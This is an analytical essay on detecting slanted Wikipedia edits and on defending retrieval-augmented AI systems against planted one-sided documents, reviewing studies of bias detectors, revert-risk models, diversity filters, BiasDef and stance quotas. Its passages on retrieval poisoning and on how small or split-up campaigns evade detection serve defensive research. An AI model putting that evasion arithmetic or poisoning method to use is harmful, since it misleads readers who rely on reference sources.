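Research on biased wording goes back at least to 2013, when Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky studied sentences in which Wikipedia's editors had attributed the bias to a single word. Human participants identified that word 37 per cent of the time, and the researchers' program did so 34 per cent of the time. Pryzant and colleagues (2020) searched 423,823 Wikipedia revisions for edits meant to make the text neutral, and collected the sentences before and after those edits in the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. They trained a program to rewrite the biased versions, and it matched the human editor's rewrite 46 per cent of the time.

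In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) described both results and asked whether general-purpose language models could do better without special training. They gave GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium sampled texts from the corpus, half of them biased versions and half neutral rewrites. Some prompts included Wikipedia's neutrality policy, and some included ten labelled examples on the same topic.

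The models were right 58 per cent of the time on average, against 50 per cent for guessing. The best combination, GPT-4 with the policy and no examples, got 63 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 64). Supplying the policy made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 per cent of the texts biased when given no examples, while Mistral-Medium erred towards calling them neutral. The models' explanations suggest that they relied on simple cues such as strongly subjective adjectives.

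These models are nearly three years old, and current ones may well do better. But the labels limit any model's score, because each one reflects a single editor's judgment that a rewrite was neutral. Another editor might object to both versions or to neither.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4 to fix biased text, it removed 79 per cent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made many changes that the editors had not made. Hired raters still judged the model's versions more neutral than the editors' in 70 per cent of cases. The model had also tidied grammar and style, which may have influenced the raters. If so, people can mistake fluent prose for neutral prose, and a public relations firm could exploit that.

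All this work concerns loaded language and leaves out whether a page gives each view its due weight. Ashkinaze and colleagues say so, and they chose loaded language because a model can judge it without outside information. Of the four edits to the dam article, only the softened verb falls within that scope. The corpus covers words that make a statement seem more or less certain, but a detector would probably still miss this edit. Wikipedia's editors often put in "said" when they neutralise a sentence, so a program that learned from them would tend to treat the word as a fix for slant.

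The Wikimedia Foundation has deployed a wording detector, Tone Check, that warns newcomers about promotional language before they publish an edit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Tone Check*, a page on the Foundation's public site for tracking engineering work, explains why the engineers built it. Of the edits in which newcomers and other junior editors added content, 56 per cent contained at least one word from a list of promotional terms. Reviewers reverted 22 per cent of those edits, about seven percentage points more than for edits without such words. Reviewers therefore left nearly four in five of the edits with a listed word in place, although many of those words were surely harmless in context.

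The Foundation began a trial on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators*, the warning appeared in 125 of the 1,377 published edits that added content in the first two weeks, or 9 per cent. The writer dismissed at least one warning in 57 per cent of those 125 edits, but this is not an error rate, because people can dismiss a correct warning. The trial's measure of false positives, set out in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, counts writers who decline to change their text and say that the warning was irrelevant, which a paid editor would have good reason to do even if the warning was correct.

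Reviewers reverted fewer of the edits that had triggered a warning than of comparable edits in a control group, 5.3 per cent fewer on desktop computers and 19 per cent fewer on phones. The analysts wanted more data before they relied on these early results. Reverts could have fallen because the writers became more neutral or because they merely swapped conspicuous words for subtler ones, a risk that volunteers at the English Wikipedia had raised with the Foundation in June 2025.

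Tone Check works in 17 languages. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Request* calls for about 1,000 labelled samples for each new language, and notes that the model also has to apply each wiki's own rules on what counts as biased. Wikis with detailed written rules will therefore get a better detector. The Croatian edition had few written rules during its capture, so it would have got a worse one.

### Omission and emphasis

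A program can detect that a paragraph is missing from a page only by comparing the page with something else. For Wikipedia, the most convenient comparison is an earlier version of the same page.

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) compared the Russian Wikipedia with a fork, a copy of the site that new owners then changed, and recorded what changed on each page. A language model helped sort the changes into groups. On the page about the medal "For the Return of Crimea", the fork no longer had a category for articles that editors should treat with caution. Its page on the name Kendra no longer had two lines about American pornographic actresses.

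The researchers knew that the fork's owners had made the changes, so any difference was of interest. A volunteer at Wikipedia can't assume that about an edit, because articles change all the time for ordinary reasons. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a count for the article on "clean coal technology", whose 39 distinct facts went through 142 rewrites in three years.

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) therefore warns researchers against judging edits in isolation. Somebody may have restored the deleted text an hour later, and a bad edit that lasts for seconds should count for much less than one that many readers see. A sensible detector of omissions would look for well-sourced material that was on a page for a long time before someone deleted it, and that nobody restored. It would find the evaluation of the Kestow Dam, but it would also find paragraphs that editors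 had rightly cut as too detailed, and a person would have to tell them apart.

Another option is to follow the lean of the whole page over time. A program could give each version a polarization score on the axis from praise of the dam to criticism of it, and see whether the page drifts. Wu and Saxena did not try this. They used the score to separate whole passages that took opposite sides, and a property that they prove for it limits what it can do with small edits:

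|PS(d₁) − PS(d₂)| ≤ ‖E(d₁) − E(d₂)‖

The detector's scores for two texts cannot differ by more than the distance between their embeddings. Replacing "found" with "said" hardly changes the embedding, so it can hardly change the score, however much the edit matters to a reader. Deleting a paragraph might change the score noticeably, provided the embedding covers the whole article and not just its opening.

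Another way to look for slant is to compare an article with other encyclopedias' articles on the same subject. The Croatian article on Jasenovac, for instance, stood out against four other language editions. Nobody seems to have tested how well software can find slant by comparing language editions. The method also needs editions that people wrote independently, and a regional dam may have an article in only one language, or in three languages with two translated from the first.

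Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, could provide a second opinion on many more subjects. But *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) cites a finding that about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resemble Wikipedia's, so those entries may have copied Wikipedia's slant.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared what the two encyclopedias cite, using 1,000 pairs of articles with nearly 600,000 citations. They sorted the citations into eight types, such as academic work, journalism and corporate publications. Grokipedia relied proportionally less on academic and journalistic sources and more on user-generated content and on the publications of think tanks and campaign groups. A detector could count citations in the same way to compare two versions of one page. The edits to the dam article removed an academic source and added some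 newspaper reports about a clinic. The shift would have been clearer in the AGRA case, where editors replaced critical material with the organisation's own publications. However, Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that the types don't measure bias or reliability. An article with 60 references can also lose one for many reasons.

The most direct check compares the page with the research itself. Suppose that a reviewer, or a language model with a good search tool, finds all ten findings on the Kestow Dam. The edited article reports all five favourable findings and three of the five unfavourable ones. That looks damning. But if an editor had dropped two findings at random, the chance that both were unfavourable would be

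5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9

or about 22 per cent. Nobody could accuse Kestow Power of anything on that evidence. If an article had dropped ten findings out of a hundred evenly divided ones, and all ten were unfavourable, the chance would be about 1 in 1,700. A check of this kind becomes convincing only when there are many omissions to count, and it depends on a complete list of the research, which is the expensive part.

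### Single edits

Wikipedia's volunteers already have software that scores each edit as it arrives. A recent system by Trokhymovych and colleagues covers 47 languages. It separates the text that an edit inserts, removes or changes, and a language model fine-tuned for each kind estimates how likely other editors are to undo the edit. Another model makes the same estimate from the page's title. A final classifier combines these estimates with other facts, including the size of the edit and whether its author had logged in.

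The training data came from 8.6 million edits made in the first half of 2022, of which editors had reverted 8 per cent. The researchers tested the system on about a million edits from the following week. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen reverted edit a higher score than a randomly chosen surviving one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. The system reached 0.88, against 0.84 for its predecessor, ORES. When they set it to flag three quarters of the reverted edits, 28 per cent of the edits it flagged had been reverted.

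The Foundation later ran a revert-risk model on edits from August 2024 onwards to choose a setting for each wiki. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives the counts at a setting that flags 15 per cent of the edits that were not reverted. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Wikipedia edition | Edits that editors reverted | Share of reverted edits flagged | Share of flags that were right |
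|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 2.7% | 56% | 9% |
| Croatian | 8.9% | 92% | 37% |
| Malay | 7.6% | 30% | 14% |

The differences between editions are large, and a volunteer in the Malay edition would get much less help than one in the Croatian edition. For slant, though, the problem is that "right" means an editor reverted the edit. The draft documentation of one of these models, *Language-agnostic revert risk*, describes its goal as finding edits that others might revert, "independently of whether they were made in good faith". The models predict what reviewers do, and reviewers tend to leave deniable edits alone. If the deletion of the Tufts study from the AGRA article were in the training data, it would be labelled "not reverted" and would train the model to treat similar edits as safe.

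The labels are even worse when the reviewers themselves are biased. If the Foundation had trained a model on edits to Croatian Wikipedia from the years when far-right administrators ran it, the model would have learned to flag edits by the administrators' opponents.

Trokhymovych and colleagues also dropped every revert that the next edit reversed, to avoid training on mislabelled edits. Suppose the employee of Kestow Power deletes the evaluation, a volunteer restores it and the employee deletes it again. The volunteer's honest restoration now counts as a reverted edit. Dropping such cases also removes many of the disputes in which somebody noticed slant and contested it.

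Deletions are the hardest kind of edit for the system to judge from text. Used alone, the models for inserted and changed text reached AUCs of about 0.74, while the model for removed text reached only 0.66. This seems natural, since added obscenities are obviously bad, whereas removed text is usually respectable whether or not it should have been removed. The system also counts changes to references without analyzing their content, so if an editor replaced a university study with a company brochure, it would record only that a reference had changed.

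The most influential feature was whether the author had logged in. A rule that flags every logged-out edit, and uses no other information, reaches an AUC of 0.75. It would miss all 26 accounts in the Portland case, which were registered, and the employee who edits the dam article from an account.

Wikidata, the Foundation's database of structured facts, has its own model, described in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025). One limitation the paper lists is that the model does not yet process changes to qualifiers or rankings. A ranking in Wikidata marks one of several values as the preferred one, and many programs fetch only that value. Changing a ranking is therefore about the closest a database comes to reordering an opening paragraph. The paper also acknowledges that publishing the code, which lets volunteers inspect the model, might help someone design edits that the model misses.

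### Accounts

An account's history contains more evidence than any one of its edits. In *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia*, Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on known cases of undisclosed paid articles, using the text of each article and the editing habits of the account that created it. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.98 for articles and 0.94 for accounts. Vandalism detection is a different task, measured on different data, so these figures don't show that paid editing is easier to detect.

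They are even less informative about the dam. The classifier is meant to detect people who create promotional articles, as the extortion ring that Wikipedia uncovered in 2015 did, but the Kestow Power employee hasn't created any articles. The known cases are also only the ones that somebody caught, so a model trained on them learns to recognize the habits of careless paid editors, and it can get a near-perfect score on a test set of other careless ones.

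Linking several accounts to one person is a separate task. *A Case Study of Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013) compared the writing style of comments on discussion pages. One comment is usually too short to identify its writer, so the study classified each comment separately and combined the results by vote. The method therefore depends on people who take part in discussions. Someone who makes unobtrusive edits to articles that attract little attention leaves few comments, and an edit that changes "found" to "said" contains no style to analyse.

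### Adding up a campaign

The vote over short comments rests on a general principle, that many weak signals can add up to a strong one. For slant the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a detector gives every edit a score for how far it leans towards one side, say towards Kestow Power. Honest edits average 0, with random variation that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The campaign's edits vary just as much but average 0.3. To judge n edits together, add up their scores and divide by the square root of n:

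Z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / √n

For an honest editor, Z still averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm that goes off when Z is above 2.33 will therefore wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest editors. For the campaign, Z averages 0.3 × √n, so the chance of catching it is

Φ(0.3√n − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

| Edits judged together | Average of Z | Chance of detection |
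|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 75% |

The employee with four edits to the dam article is nearly as safe from detection as someone with one edit. A campaign of 125 edits, the length of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians' campaign, would set off the alarm about 85 per cent of the time. These figures assume the reviewer knows which side to look for. If the alarm must catch slant in either direction at the same overall rate of false positives, detection falls to 14 per cent for 25 edits and 66 per cent for 100.

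Nobody has measured the lean of deniable edits, so 0.3 is an illustration, but the results of Ashkinaze and colleagues give a rough check on it. On average, their models flagged 63 per cent of the biased texts and 47 per cent of the neutral ones. If each flag counts as 1 and each pass as 0, the gap of 0.16 is about 0.32 standard deviations. For the best combination of model and prompt, the gap is about 0.5 standard deviations. Deniable edits should be harder to detect, because an editor had already recognised the wording in that study as biased. The number of edits needed to detect a lean grows with the inverse of its square. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, a lean of 0.5 needs about 40 edits, a lean of 0.3 about 112 and a lean of 0.1 about 1,000.

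The calculation also assumes that the random errors in the scores are independent, which is unlikely. If the detector tends to mistake technical detail for praise, it will repeatedly misjudge an honest hydropower enthusiast who adds accurate technical details to articles about dams, and the errors will add up instead of cancelling out. With a correlation of only 0.05 between the errors in one editor's scores, the alarm would wrongly flag 17 per cent of honest editors over 100 edits, instead of 1 per cent. Raising the threshold to get back to 1 per cent would cut detection of the campaign from 75 per cent to 14 per cent. At that correlation and false-alarm rate, the chance of detection would never rise above about 16 per cent, however long the campaign ran.

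The test works only if somebody has grouped the right edits together. If ten apparently unrelated accounts make ten edits each, the reviewer has to judge ten series of ten edits instead of one series of 100. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the ten series at 1 per cent, the reviewer must set a stricter threshold for each, and the chance of catching at least one of them is then about 15 per cent.

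Grouping edits by page avoids the need to link accounts, but it mixes in other people's edits. If the campaign's 100 edits are among 400 on the same page, and the other 300 are honest, the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the same as for 25 campaign edits on their own. Grouping by page also fails when a campaign makes only one or two edits to each of many pages.

A reviewer could instead group edits by who benefits from them. That would suit a case where a single company is protecting its reputation over a dam. In the Portland case, the main beneficiaries had no obvious connection except that they had all reportedly used the same public relations firm. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism could look for that connection because people inside the firm had talked.

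## Does balancing the retrieved evidence undo the slant?

A defender who cannot tell which edits belong to a campaign can still control which documents the generator receives. If every answer draws on material from both sides of a dispute, a one-sided document does less damage, regardless of who wrote it or why. But the system has to identify which side each document takes, and someone has to decide how much of the material should come from each side.

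Ordinary retrieval does not reliably balance the evidence or cover every perspective. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of systems that nobody had attacked. In one, retrievers leaned towards supporting passages, at about 58.5 per cent, and in the other, the results covered every perspective in only 40 per cent of cases.

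### Varied passages

The oldest remedy is to ask for variety. Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, builds the list of passages one at a time. At each step it picks the passage d with the highest value of

λ·Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ)·max Sim(d, dⱼ)

where Sim is cosine similarity, q is the question, the dⱼ are the passages already on the list, and λ sets the trade-off between relevance and novelty. Suppose λ is 0.5. A passage with a relevance of 0.9 that is almost a copy of one on the list, with a similarity of 0.95, gets −0.025. A less relevant but fresher passage, with 0.7 and 0.5, gets 0.1 and takes the place.

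*SMART-RAG* (Li, Hu and Wan, 2024) presents SMART, a method that selects relevant and varied passages but penalises contradictions between them. The paper's example of a contradiction is one text reporting that a treatment cut symptoms by half and another calling it ineffective. The penalty helps a little on questions with one right answer. Accuracy on a fact-verification test was 93.5 per cent with it and 92.3 per cent without it. In a real dispute, the penalty makes the method less likely to select passages from both sides.

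A third method is a defence from *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It goes by the name BRRA, though the paper gave that name to an attack that amplifies stereotypes. The defence adds random noise to the question's embedding several times, retrieves passages for each version, and prefers those that come up often and rank high. A passage tailored to one exact question should drop out of the results when the question shifts slightly.

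Wu and Saxena tested all three against their planted passages. The table, calculated from their percentages and baselines, shows how far the DeepSeek model's average answer to the Wikipedia questions moved along the polarization axis. The first figure in each pair is for a push towards the low end and the second for a push towards the high end.

| Method | 1 planted passage | 5 planted passages | 10 planted passages |
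|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.040 / 0.055 | 0.075 / 0.122 | 0.079 / 0.122 |
| MMR | 0.048 / 0.067 | 0.047 / 0.064 | 0.046 / 0.075 |
| SMART | 0.044 / 0.055 | 0.045 / 0.059 | 0.038 / 0.056 |
| BRRA | 0.038 / 0.048 | 0.071 / 0.117 | 0.075 / 0.123 |

With ten planted passages, MMR and SMART cut the planted share of the five places from nearly all to between 23 and 29 per cent, and the answers moved about half as far. With a single planted passage, they did not help, and MMR seems to have made matters slightly worse. A single passage has no near-copies, so the rule for variety gives no grounds for dropping it. The rule did drop honest pages that resembled one another, so the share of places that went to relevant honest pages fell from 54 per cent to about 22, and the planted passage had less competition. One slanted article on a wiki is closer to the single-passage case.

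BRRA barely helped. Wu and Saxena explain that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, random noise hardly changes which passages the retriever returns. They also report that only about 20 per cent of the passages retrieved under BRRA were planted. That figure is hard to believe, because the relevant honest pages almost vanished from the results and the answers moved as far as they did with no defence.

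A more basic problem is that a varied set of texts may not include opposing views. Two texts that take opposite sides on a dam will both mention reservoirs, resettlement and compensation, so their embeddings may lie close together. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, MMR would then penalise choosing both. But five texts praising the dam, one each on electricity, irrigation, jobs, tourism and flood control, would look diverse.

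### BiasDef

Wu and Saxena designed their own defence, BiasDef, around the pattern that planted passages tend to make. It works in five steps.

1. The retriever fetches 20 candidates, four times as many as the generator will read. Each candidate gets two scores: its similarity to the question and its polarization score, which places it on the axis between the opposing views.
2. The program lowers a threshold on similarity from 1 to 0. Each value of the threshold splits the candidates into a more relevant group and a less relevant group, and the program compares the polarization scores in the two.
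3. It settles on the threshold at which the two sets of scores differ most, and treats the more relevant group as suspects.
4. The first correction is for false positives. The program clears the suspects whose polarization scores are closest to those of the other group, for as long as this makes the two groups more different.
5. The second correction is for planted passages that the threshold missed. The program adds any passage whose embedding lies close to the centre of the suspect group, allowing for how spread out the group is.

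BiasDef then removes the suspects and passes on the five most relevant passages that remain.

The measure of difference in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

The program divides the polarization axis into bands. P(i) is the share of the more relevant group in band i, and Q(i) is the share of the less relevant group. In an invented example, there are 20 candidates and only two bands, moderate and extreme. Five candidates are planted, and all five are extreme and more relevant than the rest. Of the 15 honest ones, one is extreme. If the threshold falls exactly below the planted five, the more relevant group is all extreme and the other is one-fifteenth extreme, so the divergence is log 15, or 2.7. The divergence falls to 1.7 with a stricter threshold that catches only three of the five, and to 0.5 with a looser one that also takes in five moderate honest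 passages, so it peaks at the threshold that correctly separates the planted passages from the honest ones.

Wu and Saxena prove that this works whenever every planted passage is both more relevant than every honest one and further towards one end of the axis. Real planted and honest passages overlap, so the method needs its two corrections.

BiasDef handled whole planted passages much better than the methods that seek variety. The answers moved by 0.020 and 0.015 in the two directions with ten planted passages, and by 0.013 and 0.003 with one. BiasDef kept every planted passage out of the final five for more than 70 per cent of the questions. It needed no change to the language model and added about half a second.

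Wu and Saxena counted the planted passages that got past the filter, separating those that fitted the assumed pattern from those that were less relevant, less extreme or both.

| Planted passages | Missed, if more relevant and more extreme than honest ones | Missed, if not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26–29% | 86–93% |
| 5 | 19–20% | 60–67% |
| 10 | 9–11% | 31–32% |

BiasDef works better against larger attacks because a larger cluster stands out more clearly. A lightly slanted reference article stands out less, since it is only one document and its position on the axis is unremarkable. These miss rates are for passages written to take a side, so the rate could well be even higher for an article tilted by a few edits.

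### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues' Stance-Balancing Middleware is software that sits between the retriever and the generator and sets how many documents from each side get through. It does not try to identify suspicious documents.

First, a classifier labels the top 20 documents as for, against or neutral on the question. The classifier is a fairly small language model, with 355 million parameters, already trained to classify whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Yang and colleagues trained it further on 1,898 documents and tested it only on controversies absent from its training data. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three classes, was 0.889. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a class or wrongly includes other documents. The classifier was better at recognising neutral documents, with an F1 of 0.973, than at distinguishing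 documents for and against, with an F1 of about 0.85.

The middleware then takes the two highest-ranked documents in favour, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral document. If there are too few of one kind, it searches down to the fiftieth result, then fills any remaining gap with whatever ranks highest. Finally, it adds a warning to the generator's prompt that the documents may be unbalanced, with instructions to weigh the best evidence on each side and not to let a long or emphatic document settle the matter.

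Yang and colleagues tested the quota and the instruction separately, at their two highest levels of planting, to find out which was responsible for the effect. The figures are stance scores.

| Planted documents | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| In favour, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
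| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The quota alone moved the scores 0.186 to 0.287 closer to zero. The instruction alone moved them 0.019 to 0.130 closer, and had very little effect when the planted documents were against the proposition. An instruction would be weaker because a generator that may use only the documents it is given cannot weigh the best evidence for a side that those documents leave out.

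The quota didn't get rid of the planted documents. With documents planted in favour, the average number among the five that reached Claude fell only from 1.7 to 1.2. The quota mainly changed which other documents appeared alongside them. A comparison with MMR shows this more clearly. When the planted documents were against the proposition, MMR let slightly fewer through than the quota did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), yet the answers leaned to −0.148 under MMR and +0.038 under the quota. When the planted documents were in favour, the two methods were too close to separate.

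The evidence is weaker for small attacks. At the lowest attack level, two planted documents per controversy, the full middleware brought the scores about 0.11 closer to zero, but this could have been chance after correcting for eight tests. This level is the closest to subtle slant, though the attacker still planted whole documents.

Zero is also a lenient standard, because a quota of two sources on each side more or less guarantees it. A system that answered every question with "opinions differ" would get a perfect score.

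Yang and colleagues describe two ways the quota fails. When the question was whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription, the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50, so the spare place went to a third document in favour. This happened in 10 of 420 cases. When the topic was electronic voting machines, two planted documents supported the machines mainly by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposed because of their hostile tone, and they filled the places reserved for opponents. The generator then received four planted documents instead of three, and no opposing documents.

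### The dam again

Both defences rely on each document taking a side, but most of the Kestow Dam article takes none. Neither research group tested a page like that, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

BiasDef would very probably let the article through. The edits leave it about as relevant as before and probably change its polarization score only a little. If BiasDef did flag the article, the result might be worse, because BiasDef would discard the whole page, including its mention of the 4,000 displaced people.

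The classifier would probably label the article neutral, because all the neutral documents in its training data came from Wikipedia. The slanted article could then fill the quota's one neutral place and reach the generator as the impartial account, alongside two documents for the dam and two against.

What the quota could repair depends on the edit:

- The charity paragraph, if the system stores it as a separate passage, would count as favourable, and the limit of two would stop it from crowding out anything critical.
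- A sentence about displaced people that has slipped into a later passage could come back, because the quota searches much further down the ranking for critical material.
- The softened verb would stay soft. A passage in which auditors "said" that compensation came late is still critical, so it can fill a critical place with its weaker wording.
- The deleted evaluation would return only if the study exists somewhere else in the collection and ranks among the top 50 results.

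The last case shows a quota at its best. If the university has put its study online and the retriever can reach it, the system may restore the missing findings even if nobody knew they were missing. But many subjects of reference articles have no good second page. If every other page about the dam comes from the company, the ministry or the tourist board, the middleware fills the places meant for critical pages with more praise.

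Balanced labels also do not guarantee complete evidence. In the earlier calculation, deleting two unfavourable findings from an evenly divided set of ten moved an ideal reader from even odds to 4 to 1 in the dam's favour. Suppose the quota adds a campaign group's page that repeats two unfavourable findings already in the article. The documents look balanced, but the ideal reader counts each finding once and stays at 4 to 1. Only a page with the missing findings would return the odds to even.

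### False balance

On some questions, giving each side equal space is itself a distortion. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when there is a clear consensus or the evidence favours one of them. It traces the problem to reporters applying the good habit of hearing both sides to checkable facts. Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac applied false balance to the number of victims.

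The damage from a quota can exceed the damage from the slant. Suppose that of ten independent findings on the Kestow Dam, two are favourable and eight are not, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 as before. The honest odds that the dam helped are

2² × (1/2)⁸ = 1/64

or a probability of about 1.5 per cent. If Kestow Power gets two unfavourable findings deleted, the odds rise to 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. If a quota instead shows the reader two findings from each side, the odds are even. The defence has done far more for the company than its own employee did.

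A quota also reserves places for the minority side when the only documents on that side come from a campaign. A fringe view that would otherwise rank fortieth then gets one of those places.

A good model might recognise that the balance is artificial and report that one side has hardly any support. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they did not shift towards false balance when the user sounded sceptical. That is mildly encouraging, but an evenly split set of documents puts a different kind of pressure on a model than a sceptical user does. The middleware's instruction adds to the pressure from the documents, because it tells the model to reflect balance in its answer if the question is "genuinely contested" and leaves the model to decide whether it is.

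One reply is to use quotas only for contested questions. Yang and colleagues intend their method for questions that have no single widely accepted answer. Because they took their 42 topics from a public list of controversies, they did not have to make the hardest decision, which is whether a question is contested. A working system has to decide this for each question, and many questions mix fact and judgement. For example, "Did the dam leave local people better off?" depends partly on whether families' incomes fell, which is a matter of fact, and partly on whether power for 300,000 homes was worth it, which is a judgement on which informed people can permanently differ.

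The other approach is to replace the fixed quota with proportions. Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon propose that the retrieved passages should match the spread of opinion in the whole collection. They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much opinion would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In their trial system, a language model labelled each document in advance with the feelings it expressed about each subject. The system brought the retrieved passages 18 per cent closer to the overall spread on a forum for online sellers, and 40 per cent closer for reviews of one Las Vegas hotel. But on the forum, improving the balance of opinion reduced the share of business-size groups that appeared in the results from 78 to 68 per cent.

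People reading hotel reviews want to know the spread of opinion, but that spread is a poor guide for the dam, because ten pages that repeat a press release are not ten pieces of evidence. Agrawal and colleagues also estimate the true spread of opinion by treating the stored documents as a fair sample, so anyone who adds or slants enough documents changes the proportions that the system is designed to match. Basing the proportions on the quality of evidence, as Wikipedia's rule of due weight requires, would avoid this, but software that could do that reliably would hardly need a quota.

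In practice, the company that runs the AI system would decide what is contested. Its staff would write the list of topics or train a classifier to recognise them, which would set editorial policy for a very large number of answers. They could publish the list so that others could object to it, and rely on the judgement of outside bodies where those exist, as they do for vaccines and climate change, but no scientific academy has a position on the Kestow Dam. Kestow Power would have a strong reason to lobby over the label, and the label it wanted would depend on the evidence. If most of the studies were unfavourable to the dam, it would want the question declared contested.

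## Can a model learn to distrust a source by the right amount?

A quota gives a press release and a university's evaluation one place each if they take opposite sides. Ideally, the generator would give more weight to whichever deserved it. In source scepticism, a model gives a source less weight because of who wrote it, how it was made or what it may omit. This could in principle weight the two documents properly without anyone deciding which questions are contested, but only if models respond to facts about a source, and by roughly the right amount.

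### What sways a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. Each model read one web paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, then picked a side. The models sided with a paragraph more often when it was changed to be more relevant to the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either had no effect or made them side with it less often. The models saw no web addresses or dates, so the experiment could not show how they would have treated a source they recognised.

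Later studies also told models where the information came from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one detail. The tables described invented people, buildings and companies, so no model could have learned the facts in training. Most of the models preferred a government body or a newspaper to a private person or a social media user, with government first overall. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation. But when the researchers printed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, although the second copy added no evidence.

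Real news sites had much less effect. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, told them that a named site gave a particular figure, and asked again. In comparisons between two sites, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51 or 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both effects were small. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were better at moving towards figures that improved their answers, but no better at taking account of the source.

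*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) reported a test that required the model to have no prior knowledge of the source. Two observers disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped only these records and measured how many percentage points the model's choices moved. In a separate test, they changed the order of the reports.

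| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of text order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |

All seven could identify the better observer, but they differed widely in whether this affected their choice. Probability theory supplies a standard for judging these choices, although Zhang, Jiang and Lu don't count any of them as correct. With two possible answers, a report from someone who is right seven times in eight multiplies the odds of the reported answer by 7, and a report from someone who is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged. An ideal reasoner with no other evidence would always back the better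 observer and so reverse every choice after the swap, as GPT-6 Sol did.

A current model can therefore use a source's track record very well when given it. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested had to infer reliability from a site's name, which may be why reliability had so little effect. The order effects also suggest that a reordered opening, like the one in the dam article, might influence some models and not others, though two conflicting reports are very different from an encyclopedia's introduction.

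The track record measures how often a source's statements turned out to be true, so the edited article about the Kestow Dam would score eight out of eight even though it is slanted.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) comes closest to testing how models treat text that is true but partial. When models were given accurate but incomplete evidence for an answer, their confidence rose slightly. That was reasonable, because the evidence hinted at the right answer, but the result gives no sign that models treat incomplete evidence as a reason for caution.

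### Four ways to teach distrust

The easiest method is to instruct the model to be careful with what it reads. Wu and Saxena told the generator in its prompt to think critically, and the planted one-sided passages still shifted its answers. They did not test the generator without those instructions, so the instructions may have reduced the slant somewhat. Yang and colleagues did test their instruction to weigh both sides on its own, and it helped much less than their quota did. Both experiments planted whole documents of true but one-sided text.

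Other instructions have been tested only on factual disagreements, with mixed results. Zhang, Jiang and Lu gave models an organised list of the facts and then added a rule on how to weigh evidence. The rule increased the effect of swapping the track records by 39 and 47 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, but a smaller Qwen model barely responded. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate a site's reliability before revising their answers. The models' ratings correlated moderately with experts' (0.41), but the size of their revisions still barely correlated with the site's actual reliability (0.089). In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model that first judged the trustworthiness of documents scored 85.19 on a test of common misconceptions, up from 85.03.

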